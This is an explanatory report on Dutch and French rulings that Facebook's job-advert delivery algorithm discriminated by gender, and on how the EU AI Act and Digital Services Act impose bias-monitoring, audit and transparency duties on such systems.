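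On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on a complaint by Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights group. Prakken d'Oliveira, whose lawyers represented both groups, and MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* describe its reasoning:

1. Showing job adverts on Facebook is a service under Dutch equality law, so Meta Ireland, which runs Facebook in Europe, must provide it without discriminating by gender.
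2. The tests by Global Witness were enough to presume indirect discrimination.
3. Meta accepted that gender could be among the data its algorithm used, and did not disprove that this could reinforce stereotypes as the algorithm learned from clicks.
4. Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to counteract any it found, and it had not shown that it had done so.

The fourth step goes furthest. It would require Meta to look for skew in its own results, even if the company did not deliberately discriminate and could show that advertisers can't target by gender.

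The Institute's decision to call the discrimination indirect is open to question. Its own guide for employers says that using an algorithm to select people directly by sex is direct discrimination, which is almost never lawful. If Meta's models used gender as an input, the discrimination was arguably direct. Because the Institute called it indirect, Meta could have justified the practice, but it failed to do so.

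Global Witness had also found differences by age, but the Institute did not find age discrimination. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, confirmed this in an October 2026 interview for Anadolu Agency's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. Meta argued throughout the case that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

The Institute's rulings are not legally binding and it cannot fine anyone, although Dutch courts take its opinions into account. Many organisations still comply, and according to a government letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the upper house of the Dutch parliament, more than three quarters of the Institute's findings of discrimination lead to measures. A multinational that disputes the Institute's jurisdiction may be less willing to comply than a Dutch employer. A Global Witness campaigner told CNN (2025) it was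 "outrageous" that Meta had not extended its US changes to the rest of the world.

### The French decision

Global Witness made a similar complaint in France with two women's groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*. The Défenseur des droits, an independent French authority that handles discrimination complaints, issued its decision on 10 October 2025. HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* quotes the authority's finding that Facebook's system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" and is a form of indirect discrimination.

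The authority recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France deliver job adverts without discrimination, and gave them three months to respond. Meta publicly rejected the ruling, as NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm* reports. The deadline passed in early 2026, and there appears to be no public record that Meta changed its system or that the authority took further action.

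The French decision doesn't bind Meta either. If a company ignores the recommendations of the Défenseur des droits, the Défenseur can publish a special report naming the company, and can submit its views to a court hearing a related case. A jobseeker or campaign group would have to win in court to get an enforceable order. The two decisions would help their case, because they show that two public bodies considered the audience figures strong enough to require an explanation from Meta.

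### What EU rules add

Under the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, companies have duties even if no one has complained. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes AI intended for recruiting or selecting people, "in particular to place targeted job advertisements". The company that supplies such a system must assess and reduce its risks, check its training data for bias, keep technical records and logs, and design it so that people can oversee it. An organisation that uses the system, such as an employer, must follow the supplier's instructions and monitor how it works. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

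These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by the start date are exempt until their design changes significantly, so Meta and its regulators could disagree about which updates are significant.

There could also be disagreement about whether the EU's AI Act covers ordinary advert delivery. Meta could argue that it built its auction to sell every kind of advert, not to recruit. But the company asks employers to declare their job adverts and applies special rules to them, which makes it hard to argue that recruitment is not an intended use. The Act also allows suppliers to process sensitive data such as race, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, which could make racial skew easier to measure in Europe.

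The Digital Services Act already requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn, to assess each year whether their systems, including those that choose adverts, endanger fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. Platforms must reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit every year. Unlike the researchers who bought adverts on Facebook, auditors can demand the data they need. But they check whether the platform has met its duties under the Act, and are not required to run a paired test of job adverts.

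Outside researchers can also apply for internal data to study these risks. National regulators vet applicants under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025. A successful applicant could ask for the number of men and women shown each job advert, and perhaps for the action rates the platform predicted for them.

The Act requires these platforms to keep a public library of adverts that includes their main targeting settings and total reach. Meta's library goes further and breaks down the reach of adverts shown in the EU by age and gender. Anyone can therefore look up a truck-driving advert in Germany or France and see how many women it reached, without buying adverts or relying on ones that Facebook wrongly classified as political. The library doesn't give the make-up of the eligible audience, so an uneven result could still come from a list that the employer uploaded.
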